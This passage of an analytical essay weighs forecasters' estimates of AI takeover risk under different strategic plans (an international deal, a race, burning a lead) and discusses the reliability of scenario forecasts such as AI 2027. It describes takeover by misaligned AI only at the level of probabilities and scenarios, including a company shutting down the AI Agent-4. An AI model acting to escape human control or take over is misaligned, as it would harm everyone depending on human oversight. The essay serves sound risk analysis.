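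Lifland's figures give a rough idea of where advocates should put their effort. Moving ten percentage points of probability from a race to burning the lead would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 1.5 points, while moving them to a deal instead would raise it by 4.7. Working for a deal is therefore better if the same effort can shift at least a third as much probability toward a deal as toward burning the lead. On Greenblatt's more optimistic figures, the two shifts are worth almost the same, so the easier one is better. This helps explain why people who agree that a deal is safest can still disagree about what to work on.

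### Other scenario sets

Several other groups have written scenarios, and a few of these include reasonably safe futures without a treaty. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five futures in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, in which researchers list the main uncertainties and the possible values of each, then look for consistent combinations. Six uncertainties with three values each would give 729 combinations, so five scenarios can only sample them. The method helps planners find futures they might otherwise miss, but it does not show how likely those futures are.

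The scenarios include a plateau in AI capabilities. If AI stopped improving before it could escape human control, the world would avoid a takeover without needing an international deal, a lead in AI or good defences. But nobody can choose a plateau, and one looks less plausible now than when the scenarios appeared in July 2025. Buterin contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with AI that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. AI has not plateaued yet, though it still could.

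MIRI's scenarios of a US national project and of mutual sabotage threats also involve no treaty, but MIRI's team does not rate the danger of losing control as low in either. The Foresight Institute's d/acc scenario is more hopeful, but it covers in less detail how people would stop a misaligned superintelligence.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the most detailed good outcome that begins with one side acting alone, though it finishes with a treaty. These scenarios show that people can imagine safety without an initial agreement. They are much weaker evidence that it would work, because each depends on a favourable assumption, either that alignment is manageable, that defenders keep up or that progress stops.

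### How far to trust the numbers

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The individual authors' estimates more firmly support the narrower conclusion that a deal is less likely than a race to end in a takeover. Their lowest estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover under a deal is well above their highest under a race. A deal's advantage over burning the lead depends much more on which author's estimates one accepts.

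The six people's estimates are not independent, because they spent about a year on the same project, discussed the same war games, used shared models of AI progress and chose to write a scenario that recommends a deal. A shared mistake, such as expecting too fast a takeoff, would shift all their figures in the same direction. But their figures for Plan C range from 20% to 70%, which is hard to explain as groupthink.

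The plans have also received unequal attention. The AI Futures Project says that most policies look worse once somebody tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed. Plan A was tested this way, but the alternatives were tested much less thoroughly. In a comment on the project's launch post, one author said the short scenarios for plans such as B and S contained less detail and trailed off without a definite outcome. More work on Plan C might reveal problems that its rating does not yet reflect. It might also produce a better version of the plan, which people who prefer another plan have little reason to look for.

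Detailed scenarios also have drawbacks. Hamamoto reports an objection from the AI policy commentator Séb Krier that a scenario fixes assumptions in place and makes a story look more coherent than it is. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that America "makes only good choices" in the main scenario, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Lifland's 72% is a median across different ways of carrying out the plan, so it should allow for some mistakes, but it is hard to imagine how a treaty might go wrong when nobody has tried one.

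Another important assumption is that each plan starts in early 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that the most dangerous period would begin before any of the plans did. A late start would hurt plans that need months of preparation, such as inspections or a new regulator, more than a company that can pause on its own.

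The group's forecasting record is good for a subject this difficult. In a scenario written in August 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI systems that reason in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. When *AI 2027* appeared, Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

The team has also checked its own forecasts. Hamamoto reports that, on quantitative measures, AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. A provisional figure with data up to July 2026 was about 75%, and the team's August update put the range at 70–90%. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025; the scenario had predicted 85%. But METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the predicted rate.

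*AI 2027* puts Agent-4, the AI that OpenBrain has to shut down, in September 2027, 29 months after the scenario was published. If AI progress runs at 65% of the predicted speed, Agent-4 would arrive around December 2028, and at 75%, around June 2028. In either case it would be roughly a year late. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the 2027 in the title was their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were later.

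They expected the leading company to be several months ahead of its American rivals, but the top companies have been almost level. This is one of their larger misses, and it matters directly to Plan C. A forecaster can be roughly right about the speed of AI progress and still misjudge whether any company will have a lead to use up.

None of this tests the estimates of takeover risk. Forecasters improve by making many predictions and learning which ones were wrong, but the world will go through this transition only once. If the companies raced and people kept control, that would be good evidence for Greenblatt's view but not proof, since he gives that outcome a 55% chance and Kokotajlo gives it 10%, a ratio of 5.5 to one. If the companies lost control instead, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts, and the evidence would favour Kokotajlo by only two to one.

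Estimates from outside the group vary about as much. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. This estimate covers all the ways the future could go, so it is best compared with the earlier calculation across all the plans, which covered about nine tenths of the possible futures and gave a 35% chance of avoiding a takeover. A takeover need not kill everyone, so Irving may be about as worried as the *AI 2040* team. One reader of the launch post put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the major companies continued as they were. Narayanan and Kapoor are at the other extreme.
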